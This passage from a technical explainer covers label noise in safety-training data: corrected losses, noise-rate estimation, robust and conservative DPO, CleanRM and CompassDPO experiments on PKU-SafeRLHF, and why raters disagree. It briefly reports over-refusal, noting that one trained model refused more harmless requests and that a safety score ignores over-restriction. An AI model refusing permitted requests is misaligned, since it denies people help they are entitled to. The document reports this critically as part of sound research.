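Suppose the classifier gives a truly unsafe reply a probability of 0.9 of being unsafe. The logarithmic loss is then U = 0.11 if the label is "unsafe" and S = 2.30 if it is "safe". One rater in five labels this reply safe, so the ordinary loss averages 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.55, five times the loss under the true label. The replacement losses are U′ = −0.46 and S′ = 2.36. Their average, 0.8 × (−0.46) + 0.2 × 2.36, is 0.11 when computed from unrounded values, the same as the loss under the true label. The negative loss for an "unsafe" label compensates for the loss of 2.36 when a rater wrongly labels the reply safe.

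Statisticians call such a loss unbiased because its average is correct for any classifier score. It does not correct individual labels or estimate which ones are wrong.

For the logarithmic loss, the correction is equivalent to changing the training targets. Instead of 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the targets become (1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) and −ρ₀/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), which are 1.26 and −0.03 in the example. These targets average 1 for truly unsafe items and 0 for truly safe items. This is the prevalence correction applied to one label at a time. In *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) explain that for a linear classifier and many common losses, the labels affect the total loss only through a single average, so correcting that average is enough.

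The correction increases variance, meaning that the corrected loss fluctuates more from sample to sample. Subtracting the two solutions gives U′ − S′ = (U − S)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). When a rater flips a label, the corrected loss therefore changes by 1/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) times as much as the ordinary loss. The variance from flipped labels rises with the square of this factor, so a team needs more labels to average it out.

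| ρ₀ + ρ₁ | Jump from one flipped label, relative to the ordinary loss | Resulting increase in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (running example) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.90 | 10 times | 100 times |

When ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 1, the formula divides by zero. A rater with these rates is just as likely to call a safe item unsafe as to call a hazard unsafe, so the labels contain no information about which items are hazards.

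Natarajan and colleagues tested the method by randomly flipping labels in six standard datasets, none of which concerns AI safety. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 patients, accuracy was 83% when a fifth of the labels in each class were flipped and 57% when two-fifths were. The growing variance probably explains part of the drop, though competing methods also did badly at the higher rate.

In these tests, Natarajan and colleagues did not give the method the true error rates. They chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. This is risky when ρ₀ and ρ₁ differ, because agreement with noisy labels is highest at the uncorrected cut of 0.5. With enough data, the procedure would therefore favour equal rates, which leave the cut at 0.5. The researchers also deliberately misstated the rates by up to 0.4 and found that accuracy changed little. But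 the two true rates were equal in that test, and the best cut does not move if both estimates are wrong by the same amount. The prevalence calculation shows how much a small error in one rate can matter when hazards are rare.

The corrected loss can also fail with large neural networks, because they can memorise individual labels. The loss for an "unsafe" label becomes negative and keeps falling as the score rises, so a network that memorised the labels could lower its total loss without limit and learn nothing useful. The guarantee proved by Natarajan and colleagues gets weaker as the classifier becomes more flexible.

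They also propose a correction that avoids negative losses by keeping the ordinary loss and weighting errors on the two labels differently. In the example, the weight is 0.59 when the classifier contradicts an "unsafe" label and 0.41 when it contradicts a "safe" one. The "unsafe" label gets more weight because raters miss hazards more often than they invent them. This weighting puts the boundary between safe and unsafe in the right place, but the classifier's scores no longer estimate the true probability.

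### When the labels determine the error rates

All these corrections need values for ρ₀ and ρ₁. The noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine them, because different error rates can produce exactly the same labels. Suppose a team collects enough labels to know η̃ perfectly, and η̃ runs from 0.02 to 0.80. Each row of this table would explain the data equally well.

| Assumed ρ₀ | Assumed ρ₁ | Implied range of η | Implied prevalence |
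|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.89 | 5.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | 5.0% |

In the first row the raters are perfect, but even the most alarming items have only an 80% chance of being unsafe. In the last row some items are certain to be unsafe, and the raters miss a fifth of them. Error rates can't be higher than these, because some values of η would then fall below 0 or above 1.

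Scott, Blanchard and Handy worked out in 2013 what a team must assume to single out one row, and Blanchard and colleagues later extended the result. First, ρ₀ + ρ₁ must be below 1. Otherwise, one could swap the meanings of "safe" and "unsafe", replace each error rate by its complement, and get the same labels. Second, the truly safe and truly unsafe items must be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither group is a blend of the other group and something else. Reeve and Kabán use an equivalent condition, that η comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, so some items are almost certainly safe and others almost certainly unsafe.

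Under these conditions only the last row remains. The lowest value of η̃ is ρ₀ and the highest is 1 − ρ₁. Blanchard and colleagues call this solution maximal denoising, because it attributes as much of the uncertainty as possible to labelling errors. If the riskiest items are ambiguous, this solution will misattribute that ambiguity to rater error.

The assumption that near-certain items exist seems reasonable for safety data. Almost any policy would class a reply that gives the capital of France as safe and complete instructions for a nerve agent as unsafe. But such items must also be reasonably common. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator is guaranteed to converge at a fixed rate on every possible dataset, so a team that assumes only that near-certain items exist can't say how many labels it will need.

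### Estimating the rates in practice

The usual way to estimate the miss rate, ρ₁, uses an anchor point, an item that is almost certainly in one class. A team trains a classifier on the noisy labels, finds the item with the highest score and subtracts that score from 1. If the top score is 0.80, the estimate is 0.20. Because the estimate depends on one score, a single error can distort it. If the classifier mistakenly gives one item 0.95, the estimate drops to 0.05. The highest of 10,000 scores is also more likely than most to be an overestimate.

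de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single item with a group. They split the labels in half and train a scoring function on the first half. In the second half they select a group of high-scoring items, above a minimum size, in which the share of "unsafe" labels is as high as possible. Then they count. If raters labelled 80 of 100 selected items unsafe, the estimate of ρ₁ is 0.20.

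This estimate has two sources of error, and their error bound has a term for each. A small group makes the estimate noisier, with a standard error of about four percentage points for 100 items. A large group is likely to include some safe items, which inflate the estimated miss rate. If five of the 100 were truly safe, raters would label only about 76 of the group unsafe, and the estimated miss rate would be 24% instead of 20%. Raising the minimum group size therefore reduces the first error but can increase the second. The bound also holds when no item is near-certain, but it then includes a bias that more data can't remove.

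The more direct method is to have experts relabel a random sample and count both kinds of error. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model on a small clean sample and uses its predictions in place of the missing true labels, so the estimated rates include the model's mistakes. When several raters have labelled each item, a team can also use the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the raters' error rates from their pattern of agreement.

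When hazards are rare, measuring the miss rate precisely takes many expert labels. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 950 safe items and 50 hazards. If experts labelled this sample, the standard error would be about half a percentage point for the false-alarm rate and about six points for the miss rate. Having experts check only the outputs that raters labelled unsafe would cover most of the hazards and reveal false alarms, but it would reveal no missed hazards, because raters labelled those "safe".

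The sample also has to resemble the data the team wants to correct, because the miss rate may depend on how rare hazards are.

### When errors depend on the item

Class-conditional noise suits some problems well. Blanchard and colleagues developed their theory for a radiation detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Background radiation contaminates the training samples, and the stray particles look like any others of their type. Raters, however, respond to what they read, so their errors may depend on an item's content. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for testing methods that find label errors, warns that the assumption that errors are unrelated to an item's features may not hold in practice.

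In the most general model, instance-dependent noise, the error rates become functions of the item, ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x). The formula still holds for each item separately:

η̃(x) = ρ₀(x) + (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))η(x)

But the compression now differs from item to item, so the scores can change order as well as scale.

Some of this noise does little harm. Suppose raters get 40% of borderline replies wrong but almost never err on clear ones. Most labels on each type of reply are still right, so a flexible classifier with enough data will make the right decisions. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues prove that training to minimise the number of wrong decisions tolerates error rates that vary between items, provided the rates stay below one half and perfect labels would separate the two classes completely.

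Errors on borderline items can, however, make estimated noise rates too low, because the estimates rely on anchor points, which are by definition the easiest items. If raters catch 99% of blatant hazards and never flag clearly safe items such as bread recipes, the estimates will be ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₀ = 0, even if the same raters miss a fifth of all hazards. The team would conclude that its labels were nearly perfect and make almost no corrections.

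The problem is serious when raters nearly always miss one type of hazard. In the running example, suppose 100 of the 500 hazards are replies that recommend dangerously high drug doses in confident medical language. Raters without medical training miss 90 of these and only 10 of the other 400. The totals are the same as before, with 100 missed hazards, 590 "unsafe" labels and an overall miss rate of 20%. The prevalence correction still gives exactly 5%.

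The scores for the dosage replies are nevertheless badly wrong. Raters label these replies unsafe 10% of the time, so a classifier learns a score of 0.10. The class-conditional correction gives (0.10 − 0.02)/0.78, which still rounds to 0.10, but the true probability that they are unsafe is 1. The ranking is wrong too, because a reply with an ordinary kind of risk and a true probability of 0.3 would score about 0.3, well above the dosage replies.

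No other way of processing the same labels can solve the problem. If the dosage replies were instead all harmless and raters wrongly labeled 10% of them "unsafe", the replies and labels would look exactly the same. Any algorithm that sees only the replies and labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A team could flag the dosage replies by giving "unsafe" labels ten times the weight of "safe" ones, but this would also flag every harmless type of reply that raters wrongly label "unsafe" 10% of the time.

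Cleaning the labels automatically could even make them worse. The neighbour-based program that Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran on BeaverTails flags labels that differ from those of similar texts. In this example, the ten correct "unsafe" labels would be among ninety wrong "safe" ones, so the program would probably flag the correct labels as errors.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues derive a general limit from this reasoning. They compare how far each item's noisy probability η̃ and true probability η lie from one half. The ratio (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), set to zero if it is negative, is the item's relative signal strength. An item that is certainly hazardous has a signal of 0.6 if raters catch it 80% of the time, but only 0.1 if they catch it 55% of the time, so learning about it then takes more data. The dosage replies have a signal of zero because most of their labels are wrong. If 1% of all items have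 a signal of zero, in the worst case any method that learns only from the noisy labels will have an error rate at least half a percentage point above the best possible.

They also prove that ignoring the noise comes close to this limit. Using photographs labelled by human annotators, they trained a simple classifier on features from a pre-trained model, without correcting for noise, and it outperformed earlier specialised methods. This is compatible with the result from Natarajan and colleagues because the two results hold under different assumptions. Ignoring the noise is nearly the best strategy for someone who knows nothing about how the errors arise. A team that knows its raters have error rates of 0.20 and 0.02 can still correct the classifier's mistakes on replies with true probabilities between 0.50 and 0.62. The proof that ignoring noise is nearly optimal also treats a missed hazard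 and a false alarm as equally bad, which few safety teams would accept.

Information missing from the labels has to come from another source. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) derives a similar limit, proportional to the amount of noise, and treats it as a reason to collect some clean labels. In the dosage example, a random sample of 1,000 outputs labeled by experts would contain about ten missed hazards, nine of them dosage replies. An expert with medical knowledge who read those errors would notice the pattern, but a team that used the sample only to compute an overall miss rate of 20% would not.

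Random samples are more likely to miss rarer blind spots. If only ten of the 10,000 outputs were of the overlooked type, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about a third of the time. A team can improve its chances of finding them by drawing a separate sample for expert review in each subject where ordinary raters don't know enough to recognise a hazard, such as medicine, chemistry or computer security.

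## Models of error in comparisons of two outputs

A rater who ranks two replies does not label either one safe or unsafe, so a comparison has no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The only possible error is recording the ranking in reverse, and the flip rate ε is the probability of that error. But raters can also rank a pair differently without making a recording error. The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two replies' costs into the probability of each ranking, already allows for disagreement when the costs are close.

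### Close pairs

If one reply's harm score exceeds the other's by a gap g, a rater picks it as the more harmful with probability p = σ(g), where σ is the logistic function. At a gap of 0.2 the probability is 0.55, so about 45 raters in 100 would rank the pair in the opposite order. These contrary labels don't harm training, because the model learns the size of the gap from how often they occur. If every rater always picked the worse reply, a slight difference and a grave one would produce identical labels.

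The formula alone can account for much of the disagreement in safety data. If each rater picks a given reply with probability p, two raters agree on the pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². The Safe RLHF raters agreed on 66.53% of their safety labels. The formula predicts about that rate if every pair has a gap of 1.3 and nobody clicks on the wrong reply. It predicts the same rate for a gap of 1.8 and a flip rate of 10%, so we can't tell from an agreement rate how many labels are flips.

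### How flips shrink the learned gap

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that raters judge by the Bradley-Terry formula and that each label is then flipped with the same probability ε, below one half. This fits a rater who judges well but sometimes clicks on the wrong reply. It also fits a rater who clicks at random on one pair in five without reading it, which gives ε = 0.1 because half of those clicks are right by luck.

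The label names the costlier reply as more harmful either because the rater judged it so and no flip occurred, or because the rater judged the opposite and a flip reversed the label:

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and p = 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94. Then p̃ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. A cost model that fits the flipped labels perfectly learns the gap that goes with 0.86, which is only 1.82. The loss grows with the size of the gap:

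| True gap | p | p̃ | Learned gap | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 2.14 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.8997 | 2.19 | 27% |

p can't exceed 1 however large the true gap is, so p̃ can't exceed 0.9 and the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. This limit falls to 1.39 with a flip rate of 20% and to 0.85 with a flip rate of 30%. Label flips therefore shrink the largest gaps most. In the table, a reply that is worse by 8 has almost the same learned gap as one that is worse by 5.

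The ceiling is exact only for replies that raters compare directly. A cost model gives each reply a single score, so the learned gaps between replies add up. If A is worse than B by 1 and B is worse than C by 1, the two learned gaps of 0.78 add up to 1.55, while direct comparisons of A and C would give 1.42. A model fitted to all three comparisons puts the gap between A and C somewhere between these values. With a long enough chain of intermediate replies, the total gap can exceed ln 9.

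These flips preserve the order of the replies, but a cost constraint also uses the size of the scores. The classification term in Safe RLHF amounts to a comparison with an imaginary reply of cost zero, so verdicts with a 10% error rate in both directions shrink the scores in the same way. A very harmful reply that should score +5 gets 2.14, and mildly safe replies that should score −1 get −0.78. When the scores are averaged, three of the safe replies outweigh the harmful one, although it would take five to cancel it if the scores were correct.

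### Two corrected losses

Most work on flipped comparisons concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward or cost model. It scores a reply by the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the current model to its probability before training. On safety data, training raises the score of the safer reply relative to the less safe one. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also applies to training a separate reward model, and the same algebra holds for a cost model.

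Let m be the margin by which the model's scores favour the recorded order. The plain DPO loss is L(m) = −log σ(m), the same as the comparison term in Safe RLHF. There are two common ways to adjust it for flips:

conservative DPO: (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

robust DPO: [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. At ε = 0.1 it treats each label as having a 10% chance of being wrong. A large network that sees a pair once can lower the standard DPO loss indefinitely by widening the margin. The conservative loss is smallest at a margin of 2.20 and rises beyond it, which guards against overconfidence in single labels.

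But smoothing does not undo the flips. The labels in the example already give the right order only 86% of the time, and smoothing lowers that to 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.79. The learned gap falls again, from 1.82 to 1.31.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. It uses the correction that Natarajan and colleagues derived for single verdicts, with the same error rate in both directions. The robust loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the plain loss on unflipped labels, so the learned gap returns to 2.94 with enough data.

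The difference is clearest on a pair that the model already ranks confidently. Suppose one reply is plainly worse, so every rater judges the pair correctly, and the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.95. With ε = 0.1, nine labels in ten are right. The table shows how strongly each label moves the margin. A positive number widens it in favour of the correct order.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
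|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.13 |
| Robust DPO | +0.175 | −1.075 | +0.05 |

Under plain DPO, the rare flipped labels outweigh the correct ones, so training lowers the model's confidence in a correct preference. Conservative DPO lowers that confidence even when the label is correct. Robust DPO makes larger updates on both correct and flipped labels, and its average update of +0.05 equals what plain DPO would produce on unflipped labels.

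Because of this stronger reaction, the robust loss needs more comparisons when labels are noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, six times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof covers policies of a simple mathematical form and assumes that the replies in the data are varied enough. Like the corrected loss for verdicts, the robust loss can fail with large networks that memorise labels.

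Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that ε is known. In practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. Overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the example, an engineer who assumed a flip rate of 5% would recover a gap of 2.20 instead of 2.94. With a flip rate of 20%, labels could favour one order at most 80% of the time, but in the example they favour it 86% of the time. If the engineer assumed that rate, the robust loss would have no lowest point, and training would widen the gap without limit.

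### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

A single flip rate implies that raters' errors don't depend on the content of the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues drop this assumption in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate ε for each pair and trains the model to predict the recorded labels, including any flipped ones. The loss is −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)p), where p is now the probability the model assigns to the recorded order.

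This loss reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. For the confident pair in the table above, with ε = 0.1, a correct label pushes the margin by +0.04 and a flipped one by −0.27, compared with −0.95 under plain DPO. If the estimated ε is 0.5, the label has no effect. If it is above 0.5, training pushes towards the opposite of the label, because the label is assumed more likely to be wrong than right.

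FA-DPO estimates ε from the length of the replies, how improbable their wording is under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. Xu and colleagues argue that long or convoluted text tires raters and leads to more errors. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model.

As with verdicts, the labels alone can't determine the error rate, because ε = 0 with p = 0.86 fits them as well as ε = 0.1 with p = 0.95. FA-DPO estimates ε by assuming it depends only on those few properties, so the estimate is only as accurate as that assumption.

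Two of the three properties also come from the model being trained. If the model scores two replies far apart and the labels on such pairs often contradict it, FA-DPO can treat those labels as flipped. This helps when the model is right, but when the model is consistently wrong about some kinds of replies, FA-DPO could discount the labels that would correct it.

### Correction from a few clean labels

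Clean labels can avoid this circularity. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a team has reliable labels for a small part of its data, from expert audits or repeated labelling. The method works on verdicts about single replies, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to comparisons for later work. It is relevant here because it allows each item its own pair of error rates, ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x), and estimates them from something other than the noisy labels.

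A small network first estimates the two rates for each reply. CleanRM uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true label, with the same formula that corrects a prevalence. It then compares the set of replies and corrected labels with the clean set using optimal transport, which measures the least total effort needed to turn one set into the other. The effort depends on how much two replies differ in meaning and how much their labels differ. The network adjusts its estimates to reduce this effort, so that the corrected labels become more like the clean labels on similar texts. Finally, CleanRM trains a reward model with Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, using the separate rates for each reply.

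Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the Safe RLHF project. They set aside 5% of the training labels as clean and corrupted the rest by flipping each reply's label with a probability that depended on another model's predictions. They measured how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an uncorrected reward model explained 65%, one corrected with a single flip rate explained 69%, and CleanRM explained 80%. The test suited CleanRM because the simulated flip rates varied from item to item, as the method assumes. The "clean" labels were the dataset's original ones, which also contain errors.

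A clean set of this size may still be too small to reveal rare blind spots. In the earlier example, 5% of the 10,000 outputs would include only about five of the 100 dangerous dosage replies.

### Experiments with injected flips

Researchers can't easily tell which labels in a dataset are wrong, so they usually treat the published labels as correct, reverse some of them and measure how much this harms the trained model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, did this with about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for one pass through the data. An automated judge, MD-Judge, then classified the model's replies to 798 test prompts as safe or unsafe.

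Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, limits the influence of labels that the model rates as unlikely. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the loss on a few pairs whose labels the model rates as very unlikely. It also reduces the effect of the pairs with the highest losses. Dr.DPO, an earlier method, is also meant to make training less sensitive to unreliable pairs. The table gives the percentage of replies that MD-Judge classed as unsafe.

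| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 57.14 | 60.78 | 66.29 | 69.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.28 | 66.17 | 67.04 | 71.30 |
| Robust DPO | 57.77 | 59.02 | 60.90 | 65.65 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.04 | 19.92 | 24.56 | 31.95 |
| CompassDPO | 13.03 | 17.04 | 18.92 | 22.06 |

The unsafe share was 73.31% before any of this training, so reversing 30% of the labels removed about three quarters of plain DPO's already modest benefit. Robust DPO lost less, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues write that conservative DPO also slows the decline, but its unsafe share rose almost as much as plain DPO's (11.0 points against 11.9) and was higher than plain DPO's at every flip rate.

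CompassDPO did best throughout, but it already had most of its lead when no labels were flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, its unsafe share rose by 9.0 points, slightly more than robust DPO's did. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from better training in general, or from a greater readiness to refuse. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, it refused more harmless requests than plain DPO did.

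The results on larger models without injected flips should also be interpreted with caution. On Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share was 26.57% with plain DPO, 37.94% with conservative DPO and 6.64% with robust DPO. One explanation is that the original labels contain many flips, which robust DPO corrects. Another is that, at any given margin, robust DPO pushes the model more strongly toward the labelled preference than plain DPO does, while conservative DPO pushes it less strongly. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data for all the methods. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would help distinguish these explanations.

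The results also depend on the judge. MD-Judge classed 57.14% of the replies from plain DPO without flips as unsafe, while a second automated judge, from NVIDIA, classed only 19.17% as unsafe. Robust DPO did no worse with 30% flips than with none when scored by the NVIDIA judge.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in the same dataset and tested Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their method, ShaPO, identifies the 1% of neurons most related to safety and trains the model so that small disturbances to them do little harm. An automated judge compared each model's reply with the safer reply in the dataset. As the flip rate rose, models trained with plain DPO won far fewer of these comparisons, and both versions of ShaPO kept a higher win rate than the other methods.

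We can learn little about training on flipped labels from the best-performing version, because it takes its training targets from a Safe RLHF cost model that others had trained on the original labels. In Yang and colleagues' formula for its loss, swapping the two replies changes nothing, so reversing a label has no effect. The result does suggest that a team with a trustworthy cost model can use it to replace doubtful comparisons.

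The ShaPO and CompassDPO papers share several authors, so they are not independent tests. They report identical scores for plain DPO, but the unsafe share for Dr.DPO on Pythia without flipped labels is 17.04% in one and 29.95% in the other. That difference is larger than the effect on plain DPO of flipping 30% of the labels, so small differences between methods in these experiments may reflect settings or chance.

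Pan and colleagues also used their reward models, trained on corrupted PKU-SafeRLHF labels, to train two language models with 20 steps of reinforcement learning. They then attacked the two models with prompts from three test sets. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, scored the replies, with higher scores meaning safer replies.

| Test set | Qwen3-8B, no correction | Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM |
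|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.696 |
| FFT | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.582 |
| DAN | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.575 |

The correction improved safety in all six cases. TrainRef, a rival method that also uses clean labels, achieved more than half of the gain in each case, so much of the benefit may come from simply having clean labels. The comparison includes no model trained on uncorrupted labels, so it doesn't show how much of the damage CleanRM repaired. The score also doesn't measure over-restriction, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

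### Errors that all point the same way

It is hard to tell whether flip rates of 10% to 40% are realistic. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors, on several datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 38.97% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The first figure is far below the rates in the experiments, but such programs can miss errors that many raters share, as in the dosage example.

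Most of the injected flips are random. CompassDPO's tests reverse labels without regard to content. The flips in the CleanRM experiments vary from reply to reply, but they follow a model's predictions rather than a known habit of human raters. Real raters may habitually favour one kind of reply, for example by preferring a polite answer that contains harmful instructions to a blunt answer that contains none. Pan and colleagues guard against this mistake by instructing their automated judge to treat a polite reply with harmful information as unsafe and a firm refusal as safe, even if the refusal seems curt.

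Simple precautions can turn some rater habits into random label flips. If a project shuffles the positions of the two replies, a rater's tendency to click on the left-hand one will favour harmful and harmless replies equally often. Shuffling does not randomise the effect of a preference for politeness, because a reply's tone is the same in either position.

Suppose one pair in ten has a polite harmful reply and a blunt harmless one. Raters call the blunt reply more harmful 70% of the time on these pairs and make no mistakes on all other pairs. Only 7% of all labels are then wrong, fewer than in the mildest flip experiment. But a cost model that can recognise these pairs learns a gap of −0.85 on them, which wrongly ranks the harmless reply as more harmful.

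Correcting for random flips with the robust loss makes this worse. Setting ε = 0.07 to match the true 7% error rate would give a probability of (0.30 − 0.07)/0.86 = 0.27 and a gap of −1.01. Conservative DPO would shrink the gap to −0.72 but leave the order wrong. No single flip rate below one half can reverse the order, because every such correction is valid only if most labels on each type of pair are right.

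Averaging over more raters reduces random errors, but not errors caused by a preference that most raters share. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of mislabeling an obvious pair, a majority of eleven raters gets it wrong only 8% of the time. If 70% of raters choose the wrong output because it is more polite, a majority of eleven raters drawn at random gets it wrong 92% of the time.

Methods that give less weight to surprising labels could do further damage. Once a model has learned that polite replies are safer, the correct 30% of labels are the surprising ones, and CompassDPO would reduce their influence. FA-DPO, as Xu and colleagues built it, can't represent the problem. It measures how much two replies differ in length or score, but not which is longer or scores higher, and it doesn't measure tone. It would therefore estimate the same flip rate whether the polite reply was the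 harmful one or the harmless one.

CleanRM is in principle better able to correct the raters' pattern of errors, because its clean labels don't follow that pattern. If raters labelled 70% of polite harmful replies safe, the correction could still recover the right verdicts, provided experts had labelled enough of those replies.

An experiment could test all of these methods by reversing labels only on pairs where the more harmful reply is also the more polite one, and comparing the damage with that from reversing the same number of labels at random. If the targeted reversals do much more damage, the results in the tables above understate how badly real rater errors could affect a policy.

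## Why careful raters disagree about what is unsafe

Two people can read the same reply with equal care and still label it differently. One of them may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be vague, or they may disagree about what counts as harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, and argue that each needs its own remedy. The error models above treat any label that differs from the reference verdict as a mistake, whatever the cause.

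### Misread tasks, vague policies and different values

An operational failure is a mistake in carrying out the rating task. For example, a large and varied group of people rated the safety of chatbot conversations for the DICES dataset. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some labelled a safe reply unsafe because of what the user had said. Some BeaverTails raters seem to have made the same mistake. The remedy is clearer task instructions, better training and quality checks.

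When a policy is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it. Training raters can't resolve the ambiguity, because the trainers don't know the answer either. For example, a policy that bans "offensive language" leaves open whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so one rater can flag the quotation and another can let it pass while both follow the policy.

Raters with different values can disagree even when they understand the task. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Most Black raters called the reply unsafe, but most White raters did not. Training either group to give the other's answer would only hide the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about how to accommodate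 such differences.

Rewriting a vague policy can also settle a question of values without anyone noticing. In another DICES conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds kindly, talks about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. The rating policy left open whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a falsehood. Adding a sentence that permits or forbids it could make raters agree more often, but would also decide whether courtesy to the user matters more than correcting a false belief. Millennial raters were more likely to call this reply unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it.

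Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a principle they cite from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any definition of equality precise enough for raters to apply would favour some people's understanding of it over others'.

### Agreement beyond chance

A team that wants to explain disagreement first has to measure it, and the plain percentage of agreement is misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 outputs as unsafe and agree on 950. If they had flagged outputs at random, they would both have said "unsafe" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which adds up to 90.5% agreement. Kappa, which was about 0.63 for the BeaverTails verdicts, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two raters fill:

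kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

The score is so low because each rater flagged only half of the outputs that the other flagged. Both flagged the same 25 outputs, and each flagged another 25 that the other passed. If each had flagged half of all outputs, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

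alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the rate at which two labels drawn at random from the whole batch would differ. For the two raters above, it is 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.05/0.095, which is again 0.47. Alpha also works with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales, where a gap between 0 and 4 can count for more than a gap between 0 and 1.

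Both scores fall when hazards are rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate. The table shows this for two independent raters with the running example's error rates, a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Share of outputs truly unsafe | Plain agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 95.8% | 0.22 |

As unsafe outputs become rarer, two raters agree mostly on harmless outputs, and they would agree on most of those by chance. False alarms also make up a larger share of each rater's flags. When 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, a rater flags 278, of which 198 are harmless. The two raters seldom flag the same harmless output, so they disagree about most of these false alarms.

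A low kappa on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show that the raters are worse than those who scored higher on a provocative research dataset. It does mean that a single "unsafe" label in such a batch is weak evidence that the item is unsafe. Publishing the share of flagged items next to the score lets readers tell whether a low kappa reflects poor rating or a scarcity of unsafe items.

### The DICES ratings

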